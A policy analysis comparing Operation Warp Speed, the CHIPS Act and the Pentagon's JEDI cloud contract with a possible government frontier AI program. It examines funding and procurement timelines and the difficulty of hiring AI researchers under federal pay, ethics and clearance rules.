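Vaccine development usually takes about ten years, and a company normally waits for good trial results before it pays for large-scale production, because most candidates fail. Warp Speed paid for production during the trials so that doses would be ready if a vaccine worked, and the government would lose the money if it failed. Officials spread the risk over six candidates using three technologies. They chose candidates that already had some safety data and could enter large trials by the fall.

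Under Pfizer's deal, by contrast, the government promised $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses of the vaccine Pfizer had developed with the German company BioNTech, but would pay only after Pfizer had made the doses and regulators had authorized them, as Landenberger (2020) reported in *Pfizer and Biontech to receive $1.95B*. Pfizer took no federal money for research, but Moderna did, as Valverde (2020) explains in *How Pfizer’s and Moderna’s COVID-19 vaccines are tied to Operation Warp Speed*. By March 2021, Moderna's contracts included $954 million for development and $4.94 billion for doses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021).

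The first Americans vaccinated outside the trials, on December 14, 2020, received the Pfizer vaccine. Pfizer wanted a guaranteed customer but did not need the government to run or fund its laboratory. Moderna's vaccine, which regulators authorized four days later, is better evidence for the value of public research money, since government scientists also helped to design it.

By the end of October 2020, the health department had committed $13.3 billion to vaccines but paid out only $1.3 billion. Vaccine companies could plan around the commitments long before the cash arrived. BARDA and the Pentagon eventually committed about $29 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. At their third-quarter 2026 rate, the four hyperscalers spend that much on capital investment in 13 days.

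Clinical trials and manufacturing slowed Warp Speed more than Congress or the contracting officers did. Pfizer and Moderna began their final trials in late July and needed more than four months to recruit volunteers, give two doses and watch for side effects. The program's goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, but companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Some manufacturers waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had taken one week before the pandemic. To help, the government put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, got visas for foreign technicians and arranged to lend 16 Pentagon staff to two factories as quality inspectors.

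### An Operation Warp Speed for AI

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposed an AI version in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, July 2025). He rejected a new Manhattan Project, citing a workshop at which forecasters and policy experts doubted that the government could manage AI development directly when the leading researchers work for companies. Under his plan, the government would set the goal of an AI system that does machine-learning research well enough to fit ten years of progress into one. It would define the tests for reaching that goal, fund a few ambitious projects at public laboratories and startups, coordinate computing and power, and protect developers from foreign spies. Laye was "certain" that the right effort would achieve the goal within a year.

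He gives no budget and supports the one-year estimate only with the vaccine precedent. His plan also omits advance purchases, which were central to Warp Speed. Suppose Congress promised $50 billion to the first developer whose model passed a set test. Vaccine companies had a clear test because regulators already had procedures for judging whether a vaccine was safe and effective. An AI developer could train its model to do well on the government's test without making it much more useful for anything else. Officials could reduce this problem by keeping the test secret or choosing a narrow task, such as finding flaws in a particular set of military software.

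A harder problem is that AI developers already take the risk that vaccine companies would not. They order chips and data centers years before they know how good the models will be. A $50 billion prize would equal about three weeks of the hyperscalers' capital spending, so it would probably change their plans very little. Advance purchases might do more for products that private customers won't pay for, such as a data center that could withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

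An AI program could share several of Warp Speed's other advantages. The companies already have the expertise, and both the Pentagon and the Energy Department can sign other transaction agreements. Priority ratings would also help with American suppliers. But BARDA could reserve factory space in 2020 for less than $1 billion, while developers have already booked much of the country's AI computing capacity under contracts worth hundreds of billions. Congress was also responding in March 2020 to a disease that was closing its members' own offices, and AI would have to cause a similarly visible emergency for Congress to provide money in eleven days.

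### The CHIPS Act

Members of Congress introduced the first CHIPS bills in June 2020 to reverse the decline of American chip manufacturing. The annual defense law authorized the subsidies in January 2021 but provided no money for them. The Senate passed a bill with funding in June 2021, and negotiations with the House lasted another year. President Biden signed the CHIPS Act on August 9, 2022. It provided $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research.

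The Commerce Department then needed another 25 months to sign its first award. It had to set up an office, hire staff and write a strategy before it could invite applications in February 2023. *CHIPS NOFO Commercial Fabrication Facilities Frequently Asked Questions*, from NIST, the Commerce agency that ran the program, lists five stages: a statement of interest, an optional pre-application, a full application, a detailed check of the company's claims, and the final award. The department first agreed on preliminary terms with a company in December 2023 and announced the first final award in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

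GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) describes how officials reviewed applications for CHIPS Act funding before making awards. Companies submitted 103 applications, and officials judged them against six criteria. National and economic security counted most. The other five were customers, finances, technical plans, workforce, and wider effects such as community investment. The reviewers examined foreign ties and supply chains, interviewed potential customers, visited sites and sometimes hired consultants. They also calculated how large a subsidy each project needed, and negotiated a share of any unexpectedly high profits for the government in 27 of the first 40 projects. Some projects also faced environmental reviews, though Congress exempted certain projects from these in October 2024, a month after the first award.

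Some of this work was sensible, because each award covered only part of a project's cost (the median was 14%) and a company could take the money and then fail to finish the factory. Commerce therefore pays after a company reaches agreed milestones. But the officials could also work fast. After two years spent mostly on preparation, they signed awards worth about $30.7 billion between September 2024 and the end of January 2025, as the Biden administration was ending. Those awards made up nearly all the factory grants they had made by mid-2025.

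Commerce was slow to pay out even the awards it had signed. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that it had paid $13.1 billion by April 2026, about 42% of the total direct funding. Commerce certified the first complete factory, a TSMC plant in Phoenix, in June 2025, but TSMC had started building it before the law passed. Completion dates run as late as 2033.

Waiting for the subsidy also delayed some private building. The Congressional Research Service found that Samsung and TSMC postponed production at new plants while their awards were uncertain. GlobalFoundries reportedly held back construction plans until Congress passed the law. Skilled labor and customer demand also contributed to delays. But an economic study the Service cites found that other chipmakers were hiring in expectation of subsidies from June 2021, more than a year before the law passed. A promise of public money can therefore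 speed up or slow down construction before any money arrives, depending on how credible the promise is.

A new president can also reopen the deals. In March 2025 President Trump urged Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act. His administration renegotiated awards with several companies, took shares in Intel and removed Intel's remaining construction milestones. Commerce also canceled research awards worth $7.8 billion, out of the $11 billion Congress had provided for research. Twelve companies with preliminary terms still had no final award in June 2026.

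The reviews would harm an AI program more than they harmed chip factories. A new chip factory takes two to five years to start operating, so a two-year award process roughly doubles the fastest schedule. A company can build a large data center in less time than Commerce took to sign its first award.

### JEDI and its successor

The Pentagon already had money for cloud computing, so the delays in its Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) program came mostly from purchasing. Officials started the program in 2017 as a general-purpose cloud for the whole military, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft, Amazon to Split Contract as $10 Billion Deal Canceled*. In July 2018, they invited bids for a single contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. But the Pentagon guaranteed the winner only $1 million and expected to spend about $210 million in the first two years, according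 to CRN's *7 Things To Know About JEDI And DOD’s Revised Cloud Strategy*.

The Pentagon planned to choose a winner for its JEDI cloud contract in 2018, but complaints about the bidding delayed the decision until 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Department of Defense Cancels the Controversial $10B JEDI Cloud Contract*. Oracle objected to awarding the whole contract to one company and to requirements that it could not meet. It lost its challenge at the Government Accountability Office in November 2018 and in court the following July. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019, and Amazon sued the next month.

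A company that thinks an agency has broken the purchasing rules can complain to the agency, to GAO or to the US Court of Federal Claims. It can protest before the award if the competition looks unfair, as Oracle did, or afterward if it thinks officials misjudged the bids. It must show that the mistake hurt its chances. At GAO, the agency normally has 30 days to produce its records and defend its decision, and the protester then replies. Work is usually suspended while GAO decides, but the agency can override the suspension if the need is urgent. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always follow its advice. In recent years about half of protesters have obtained some relief, usually because the agency corrected its mistake before GAO ruled.

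GAO's 100-day limit does not apply in court. A judge must decide whether to suspend work, considering the strength of the protester's case and who would suffer from a delay. Amazon argued that the Pentagon had misjudged the bids and that President Trump had turned the decision against the company because he disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos. In February 2020 the judge stopped work on the contract, finding that officials had probably made a mistake in assessing Microsoft's prices. The Pentagon reassessed the bids and chose Microsoft again in September, but the lawsuit continued.

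On July 6, 2021, the Pentagon canceled the JEDI contract. The plans for it were several years old, and John Sherman, the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, said they were developed "when the department's needs were different", according to the Air Force Sustainment Center's *DOD Aims for New Enterprise-Wide Cloud by 2022*. A spokesperson told Nextgov that JEDI no longer met the Pentagon's requirements, as reported in *The Pentagon’s Cloud War is (Finally) Nearing Conclusion* (2021).

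The replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, divided the work among several companies. At first the Pentagon thought only Amazon and Microsoft could do it, but it left room for others. The law firm PilieroMazza suggested in *DOD Cancels $10 Billion JEDI Contract, Takes New Direction on Cloud Procurement* that leaving room for others might be a way to prevent protests. Officials sent the request for bids to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle on November 19, 2021, and planned to award contracts in April 2022. In March they postponed the awards to December, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOD delays JWCC cloud contract awards to December* (2022). All four companies won contracts, with a combined limit of $9 billion. One of the contracts, Washington Headquarters Services' *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022), is dated December 7, 2022, 383 days after the request.

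The lawsuit accounts for only about 20 of the program's 63 months. The Pentagon took 25 months to choose Microsoft, partly because of Oracle's protests. After canceling that contract, it took another 17 months to replace it, even though there was no losing bidder to sue and the four companies already sold cloud services to the public.

The Pentagon's solution would also be a poor fit for a central AI project. Awarding a contract to every capable company prevents protests because nobody loses, but the companies then compete for each order. A government that wanted most of its chips in one place would have to choose one site and probably one main contractor. With billions of dollars at stake, the losing companies would have a strong reason to protest, unless Congress or an emergency exception let the government award the contract without competition.

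### Private building times

xAI built Colossus in just over four months. Berg and Ho note that people in the industry would typically call 16 months very impressive for a similar project. Part of the explanation is that xAI put the computers in an empty appliance factory in Memphis and ran many of them on portable gas turbines, so it did not have to put up a new building or wait for a full grid connection. It began running turbines before it had air-pollution permits, which led to a long dispute with residents and environmental groups. A federal agency could find an empty building too, but it would be much harder for one to start without permits.

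Larger sites take longer. Crusoe, a data-center developer, started work in June 2024 on the Abilene, Texas, site that OpenAI uses. The first computers were running there 15 months later, by September 2025, and Crusoe planned to have all eight buildings, with 1.2 GW of power, ready by mid-2026, about two years after work began. By comparison, the CHIPS office had not yet signed its first award two years after Congress funded it.

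New AI models arrive much faster than data centers. From February to November 2025, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 came out an average of 55 days apart, each at or near the top of the main benchmarks. At that rate, developers would have released about five such models between the first pandemic funding law and the first vaccinations, seven while the Pentagon was assessing the four cloud bids, and fourteen between the CHIPS Act and its first award.

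A delay matters less for chips than for models, because a two-year-old chip is still useful. But a delay is expensive if the contract specifies the chip at the start. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, as Berg and Ho assume, a program that waited 25 months and then bought the chips in its original plan, at their original price, would get about 42% less computing than a new buyer with the same budget. An agency could avoid this by ordering an amount of computing instead of a particular chip, but it would then have to define how to measure the computing, and losing bidders could challenge the definition.

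### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation down to what the law requires and what they considered essential. By the end of the year they had published a shorter version of the whole rulebook, which agencies could use before the formal rulemaking was finished. In November 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would replace many of its separate program offices with managers in charge of whole groups of programs. These managers would have more freedom to shift money and would favor commercial products. Congress wrote some of these changes into the defense law of December 2025.

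These changes help an agency that wants to buy something a company already sells. In August 2025 the government's central purchasing agency made deals that let federal agencies use ChatGPT or Claude for $1 for the first year. Those deals are weak evidence that purchasing in general has become faster, since the companies were almost giving their products away. The Pentagon's AI contracts of July 2025 used other transaction agreements, which had existed for decades.

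The main delays in the three older cases would mostly remain, because the new rulebook cannot repeal the laws that create the right to protest and require an appropriation. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (March 2026) still found that purchasing problems and a shortage of classified computing were delaying or killing federal AI projects. Former Trump officials founded the institute, so it had little reason to play down the administration's reforms. It asked Congress to let every agency sign other transaction agreements and pay for AI without dividing the money into separate accounts for research, purchases and operations.

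The best evidence of shorter times comes from the CHIPS program, whose grants are not subject to the purchasing rules. According to GAO, Commerce reopened a call for suppliers of materials and equipment in October 2025 and had made awards for seven projects under it by mid-July 2026. That is nine months at most from the reopening, compared with 19 months from the first call to its first award. The office already had staff, forms and a budget, and all seven awards went to three companies with relatively small projects. Some of these companies may have applied under the original 2023 call. Still, the improvement fits the experience of 2020, when BARDA moved quickly because it was already established.

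### The fastest plausible schedule

An emergency program could train a model in about a year if it used data centers that companies had already built. If it built its own gigawatt site, its first model would take about two years. If the site went through the ordinary budget process, the first model would come nearly five years after officials began planning.

| Months from the start | Emergency law, existing data centers | Emergency law, new site | Ordinary budget, new site |
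|---|---|---|---|
| Money available | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24 |
| First main contract | 3 | 3 | 37 |
| First computers in use | 6 | 18 | 52 |
| First trained model | 12 | 24 | 58 |

The emergency schedules start when the president asks for the money. They assume that Congress acts as fast as it did in March 2020, provides money that lasts several years, gives the work to the Pentagon or the Energy Department, and lets officials choose contractors without competition. The first contract comes in month three because BARDA had agreements with several vaccine companies within three months of the funding law. If the program uses existing data centers, it spends the next three months moving in, securing the computers and doing small test runs. It then trains the main model for 100 days, as Berg and Ho assumed, and has a little under three months to refine and test it.

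The new site follows Abilene's schedule, with the first computers running 15 months after the contract and the full gigawatt running after about 24. The program trains its first model in the early buildings, because waiting for the whole site would add nine months. Officials could save some of this time by choosing federal land with enough power nearby in advance, but a shortage of turbines or transformers could easily add more time than that saved.

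On the ordinary schedule, officials would start drafting a request in April 2027 for the fiscal year that begins in October 2028. Assume that Congress then passes a stopgap until late March 2029, the same time of year to which House appropriators proposed extending the current one. Assume also that the purchase takes as long as the Pentagon's second cloud competition and that nobody files a bid protest. The program would then get its first computers in August 2031 and its first model in early 2032.

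The one-year schedule is the easiest to disrupt because the companies would have to hand over machines they were using for customers and their own research. If they refused, the government could try to compel them under the Defense Production Act, and a court could suspend the order while it considered the case. The schedule also depends on starting with a company's latest model, its training software and the people who know how to use them. Developers would probably release six or seven leading models during the year, and a new government team that started without one would spend much of that time learning what the companies already knew.

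## Tech Force: whether the government can hire frontier AI staff

The US Tech Force, the largest recent federal attempt to hire technologists, set out in December 2025 to recruit 1,000 of them. Eleven months later, about 500 had started work. Most are early-career engineers hired to modernize government software. The experts a frontier program would need are much more expensive. Anthropic's average employee costs more than six times the top civil-service salary.

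### Tech Force's first year

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, runs Tech Force and wants to recruit about 1,000 people a year, for terms of one or two years, at $150,000 to $200,000. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, lists projects such as bringing AI tools into agencies, building applications and updating old data systems. None of the listed work involves training frontier models. The program therefore shows little about whether leading AI researchers would work for the government, but a lot about how long the government takes to hire technical staff it has already decided to hire.

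OPM tests and screens the applicants, then puts them on shared lists that agencies choose from. Each agency does its own hiring and background checks, and pays the salaries from its existing budget because the program started without its own appropriation. Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, so to save time OPM used a legal authority called Schedule A, which lets agencies skip the formal ranking of applicants.

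| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| December 15, 2025 | launch, with the first recruits expected by March |
| February 2, 2026 | first applications close |
| mid-April | more than 700 candidates on the lists |
| late May | about 200 hired, 10 of them at work |
| June | about 60 at work |
| September | original target date for 1,000 |
| mid-November | about 500 at work |

Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) and FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) report the May figures from Kevin Hennecken, the program's director. *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (Alder, 2026) gives the latest count. Kupor, OPM's director and a former venture capitalist, told Nextgov/FCW in May, "I'm learning the government hiring process does take time."

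Much of the delay came after OPM had found the candidates. Agencies must normally consider laid-off federal employees first when filling a job, and OPM had to explain to their personnel offices that this rule did not apply to Tech Force. These offices were also not used to hiring from a central list. At the housing department, background checks were only beginning in late May. Pete Waterman, who runs the federal program that approves cloud services, wrote in August that the legal preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. Alder reported that he was temporarily placed on administrative leave because of the post.

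By federal standards, though, the program is doing fairly well. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in the year to October 2024, half as many as Tech Force hired in a similar time. The US Digital Corps, an older program for early-career technologists, had 70 fellows in its 2024 class. Between June and November 2026, Tech Force added almost 90 people a month. If it keeps up that pace, it will reach 1,000 people around May 2027, about eight months late. The housing department's chief information officer, Eric Sidle, called the candidates impressive and said he would hire 50 to 100 of them if he could.

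The larger problem is that the government had just lost far more technologists than it was trying to recruit. Nextgov/FCW put the losses from the administration's 2025 cuts at almost 20,000 technology workers, while FedScoop, using OPM's data, counted more than 16,500 in information technology jobs alone. By November, Tech Force had replaced about 3% of the lower number. The administration also closed 18F, a team of technologists who built software for other agencies, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Across the government, 386,826 people left between January 2025 and January 2026 and about 122,000 joined, according to Fortune (2026).

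Most of those who left resigned or retired, so far fewer were laid off. But an engineer deciding whether to leave a secure job for a federal one would probably still consider the total. The new recruits also have less experience than many of the people they replace. Tech Force pays them at grade GS-14, near the top of the General Schedule. One person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that the recruits lack the usual skills of that grade and that their pay might hurt morale on the teams they join. A new Digital Corps fellow in Washington starts at $86,000.

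The Pentagon got its own branch of the program, War Force, at the end of June 2026 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). It seeks engineers who can adapt existing AI and data systems for military units and work alongside the people using them. OPM hoped for hundreds of qualified applicants, according to its *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*. Applicants had to be US citizens able to obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance, and they had less than two weeks to apply. A military needs such engineers regardless of who builds the models, but a frontier developer would employ most of them in customer support rather than research.

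### What frontier developers pay

*Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports, from the company's amended prospectus, that Anthropic's employees cost it an average of $106,920 each per month in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $1.28 million a year. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI gave its employees an average of about $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, on top of their salaries.

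The highest individual offers are far larger. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. One year of that would pay more than 300 civil servants at the General Schedule ceiling. Kabir mentions another Meta recruit, whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, who left in September 2026 after a year. Such packages usually pay out in stages, so the recruit probably gave up most of the money.

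Anthropic's average needs some unpacking before anyone compares it with a federal salary. Stock made up about $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, which summarizes a Business Insider report. The remaining $600 million or so paid for wages, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes:

$600 million ÷ 5,300 employees × 4 quarters ≈ $450,000 a year

A civil servant at the top of the General Schedule earns about $197,000, and benefits add perhaps a third to that cost. Private AI developers pay less than twice as much in cash. Most of the difference in total pay comes from stock, which no agency can offer.

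The average covers lawyers, salespeople and office managers as well as the few hundred people who design and run the training of new models. Researchers probably earn more than the average and many other employees less. The accounts also generally value stock at its price on the day the company grants it. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, so someone who joined early in 2025 may hold shares worth more than ten times their recorded cost, even after the company issued many new ones. To that person, even a federal offer that matched the average would look like a large pay cut.

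### The cost of a thousand people

Suppose the government matched Anthropic's average for 1,000 people and paid it all in cash:

1,000 × $106,920 × 12 = $1.28 billion a year

At the General Schedule ceiling, the same people would cost about $200 million in salaries, or $1.1 billion less. That difference is less than 1% of the $129 billion a year that a program of Manhattan Project size would receive. The four hyperscalers spend $1.28 billion on capex in about 13 hours. Based on Rijo's figures, the same sum would have paid for about three weeks of Anthropic's short-term compute in the third quarter. Even Anthropic's entire staff of 5,300 would cost about $6.8 billion a year.

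Paying those 1,000 people, however, would cost slightly more than the entire $1.2 billion that the Energy Department's new AI office requested for fiscal 2027, leaving nothing for computers. Staff are also a major expense at Anthropic, which spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

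Those two figures add up to $12.1 billion, the same total for Anthropic's spending that Kahn divided into $9.7 billion for research and $2.4 billion for serving customers. Kahn's amounts therefore probably include staff as well as computers. If four-fifths of the computing went to research, research computing cost about $14 billion a year in early 2026, well below the $19 billion that Kahn's figure implied. A government that wanted to match one developer's research would then have needed less money for chips and a larger share of its budget for people.

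A program with a large compute budget can afford frontier AI salaries. The obstacles are federal pay laws and the political difficulty of changing them.

### Ways around the pay ceiling

Congress ties the General Schedule pay ceiling to the salary of a mid-level political appointee. An agency can add a recruitment bonus, but a separate limit caps an employee's total pay for the year at about $250,000, roughly a cabinet secretary's salary. Schedule A changes how agencies choose people but does not affect their pay. Special salary rates, which OPM can set for hard-to-fill occupations, raise pay at the lower grades but generally stop at the General Schedule ceiling.

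Critical-position pay goes higher. An agency can request it for a job that requires extremely rare expertise and is important to the agency's mission. The salary can rise to the cabinet level, or further with the president's written approval. The law allows only 800 such positions across the government at one time. Those positions would be enough for the core team of a few hundred researchers that Aschenbrenner imagined, if a president were willing to approve million-dollar salaries and other agencies gave up their claims to the positions. They would not cover all the engineers who keep a large cluster running.

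Congress has also exempted whole professions and agencies from the normal pay scale. The health department can set separate pay for certain scientists, which is how the immunologist Anthony Fauci earned more in 2019 than the president, whose salary is $400,000. The Department of Homeland Security can pay cybersecurity specialists up to the vice president's salary, and sometimes more. Congress granted that power in December 2014, but the department didn't start using it until November 2021.

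National laboratories have the most room to raise pay. In recent years the California laboratories have typically advertised jobs for machine-learning researchers at about $130,000 to $250,000, close to the civil-service range, but the law allows them to pay much more. In 2025 the government would reimburse a contractor up to $671,000 for one employee's compensation, and an agency head can make exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills the agency cannot otherwise obtain. A laboratory's contractor could also pay above the limit from its own funds, but the contractors' fees are too small to support many such salaries.

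| Employer or pay rule | Approximate yearly amount per person |
|---|---|
| US Digital Corps, starting salary in Washington | $86,000 |
| Tech Force | $150,000–200,000 |
| General Schedule ceiling, 2026 | $197,000 |
| Critical-position pay without the president's approval | $250,000 |
| Anthropic, average cash pay and benefits | $450,000 |
| National laboratory contractor, usual reimbursement limit | $671,000 |
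| Anthropic, average including stock | $1.28 million |
| OpenAI, average stock alone, 2025 | $1.5 million |

A laboratory could therefore match Anthropic's average cash pay under existing law. But it would have to explain to its weapons physicists why a new colleague earned three times their salary, and the Energy Department officials who approve its salaries would also have to defend the difference.

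Congress lets the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, set its own salaries without the usual federal ceiling and pay them from electricity sales. By 2020 its chief executive was earning about $8 million a year. President Trump called the amount ridiculous, dismissed the chairman of the board and said the job should pay no more than $500,000. The board kept the chief executive and continued to pay him millions. A public AI corporation could have the same legal freedom, but Congress would have to create it, and members of Congress have earned $174,000 a year since 2009. Their constituents might accept high pay for people working on a visible emergency, but would be harder to persuade if a company could employ the same researchers to do the same work at no cost to taxpayers.

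### Borrowing staff from companies

An agency can avoid having to match private salaries by borrowing people who expect to return to their companies. About 40 firms support Tech Force. OPM's first list included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it later added nine more companies, including Scale AI and Cognition AI. Anthropic is on neither list. The companies offer training, promise to consider former Tech Force members for jobs, and nominate experienced managers who take unpaid leave from their companies to lead the younger recruits.

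For these managers, taking unpaid leave raised a legal problem with their stock. A criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 209, bars outsiders from paying or supplementing a federal employee's salary for government work. A manager on leave might hold restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that the company delivers on set dates. If some came due during government service, the company might appear to be paying a federal official. OPM called this "an existential challenge" because nearly everyone it wanted from the private sector had such stock.

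After a January 2026 memo from Hennecken, the Justice Department considered whether stock units awarded before government service may continue to vest during it. Its March 3 opinion, summarized on the Office of Government Ethics' page for *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), found that this is lawful "as a facial matter", meaning in general, though the details of a particular case could still make it illegal. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) quotes Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, who objected to hiring "individuals who may still be beholden to an outside employer".

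Her concern would be much more serious in a frontier program than in one that repairs benefits websites. An OpenAI engineer might spend two years on leave running a government training project while their OpenAI shares continue to vest. The engineer would gain if the project bought OpenAI's technology, and might lose if it built a model that replaced OpenAI's in federal agencies. A separate conflict-of-interest law, which still applies after the March opinion, would probably bar the engineer from both decisions without a waiver, and the government would want an expert for exactly those decisions.

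Companies have lent the government few staff so far. In May, OPM had three or four company managers going through the hiring process and a little over 15 in line behind them. The Army had made a smaller arrangement in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives, including senior people from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Reserve while they kept their company jobs. Part-time officers can give useful advice, but they can't run a 100-day model training project on a few weeks' service a year.

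Agencies can also borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and repay the lender for salaries above the federal ceiling. The act does not cover ordinary companies, where most of the relevant experts work. An agency can get those experts without hiring them by buying their employer's services at a fixed price, since federal salary limits do not apply to what a commercial supplier pays its staff.

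### Whether a mission can replace pay

Some advocates of government AI think a public organization would not need to match private pay. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy center, proposes that the government own and run its own AI systems, from computers to models. Its plan is to staff them with people who want to serve the public and are expected to do so at lower cost. Lockwood, who tracks the Genesis Mission's supercomputers, calls this unrealistic. He left the Energy Department's computing center in Berkeley for Microsoft in 2022.

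Several good examples support the Accelerator's side. Mikey Dickerson left Google to help repair HealthCare.gov, the government's failing health insurance site, and in 2014 became the first head of the US Digital Service. Paul Christiano, who led a safety team at OpenAI and helped develop a standard method of training chatbots, joined the federal office that tests AI models in 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to give up OpenAI stock worth most of his family's wealth rather than promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI later dropped the condition and let him keep the shares.

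Anthropic's accounts show that it set aside $2.0 billion in the third quarter to match employees' gifts to charity, which means that its staff were giving away stock on a very large scale. Many of them evidently care about something besides their own wealth, and some have already made more than they could spend. A researcher with $20 million in vested shares may not care much whether the next job pays $200,000 or $1 million. Tax law also makes the move to government easier, because an official who must sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can usually postpone the capital gains tax by reinvesting in Treasury securities or broad funds.

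But Christiano and the researchers in Britain chose to work at offices that test AI for dangers. Safety-minded researchers may well refuse to join a project meant to build a stronger model before China does. The military connection would put off others. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Anthropic's employees also believe in their company's mission, and they can pursue it without giving up their colleagues, their computers or their stock.

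Tech Force is a weak test of the argument. Its salaries are good for a recent graduate, so the 500 recruits are not evidence that people will sacrifice much to join. The partner companies also promise that the experience will count when recruits later look for private jobs.

On this evidence, a mission could attract dozens of excellent people, perhaps a few hundred in an emergency. The Accelerator is right that such people exist. Lockwood's objection is stronger for a full laboratory, which also needs hundreds of engineers to find faulty chips at night, write data-processing code and keep training runs from failing. Few of these engineers are rich enough to ignore pay, and any rival developer would hire them.

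### Clearances and citizenship

A secret program would shrink the pool of candidates further because its staff would need security clearances. Clearing a typical new federal employee takes two to six months or more, according to LawAI, and foreign business ties can lengthen the process. In six months, a new employee at a frontier developer could already have worked on a released model. In September 2026, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance as it tried to rebuild after the previous year's cuts (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The wait held up even people who were willing to accept federal pay.

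How long a security clearance takes depends partly on its priority. Officials have cleared political appointees in days or weeks when an agency head or the White House wanted them quickly. LawAI recommends interim clearances, which let people start work once an initial check finds no problem. It suspects that agencies underuse them because they overestimate the chance that the full investigation will go badly. If the president personally wanted 300 researchers, the government could probably finish most of their checks in a month or two.

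Security clearance rules would limit whom the government could hire, because normally only US citizens can hold a clearance. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of these authors, 38% of those working at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Where people went to college is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of the foreign graduates have since become citizens, but a citizens-only rule would still exclude a large part of the workforce. A rule against close foreign ties would exclude more. National laboratories employ many foreign scientists on open research, but since 2025 Congress has barred Chinese and Russian citizens from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless the Department of Energy grants a waiver.

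The Manhattan Project was more flexible. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, while the United States was at war with Italy, and he became an American only in 1944. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, both refugees from Europe, had become citizens in 1941. But the project also admitted Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British delegation, who gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Both precedents matter to an AI program because Aschenbrenner wants the state involved largely to keep foreign spies away from the models, and wider recruitment would make that harder to guarantee.

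Secrecy has drawbacks for citizens as well. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, or at least by being known for a product that millions of people use. They could do neither at a secret site, which might also restrict their travel and later employment. A program could keep most of its work unclassified and clear only the people who handle finished models. This would make it easier for staff to join, but it would also give foreign intelligence services more people to approach.

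### Whether headcount still matters

AI may soon make the number of human researchers less important. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers accelerate too. As a result, outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

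Anthropic has nevertheless kept hiring, growing from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to EconoTimes. Many of the new employees presumably work in sales and other jobs outside research. A company that expected AI to replace its researchers next year might still want them this year, because they decide which experiments to run and notice when an AI system's results are wrong.

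If AI takes over more of that work, pay law would hinder a government laboratory less, because it limits researchers' pay but not spending on computing for AI agents. A team of 200 people with a large budget for agents might do work that once needed 1,000, and critical-position pay could cover the whole team. The money for the other 800 salaries would go to compute, where the limits are appropriations and the supply of chips rather than Congress's ceiling on pay.

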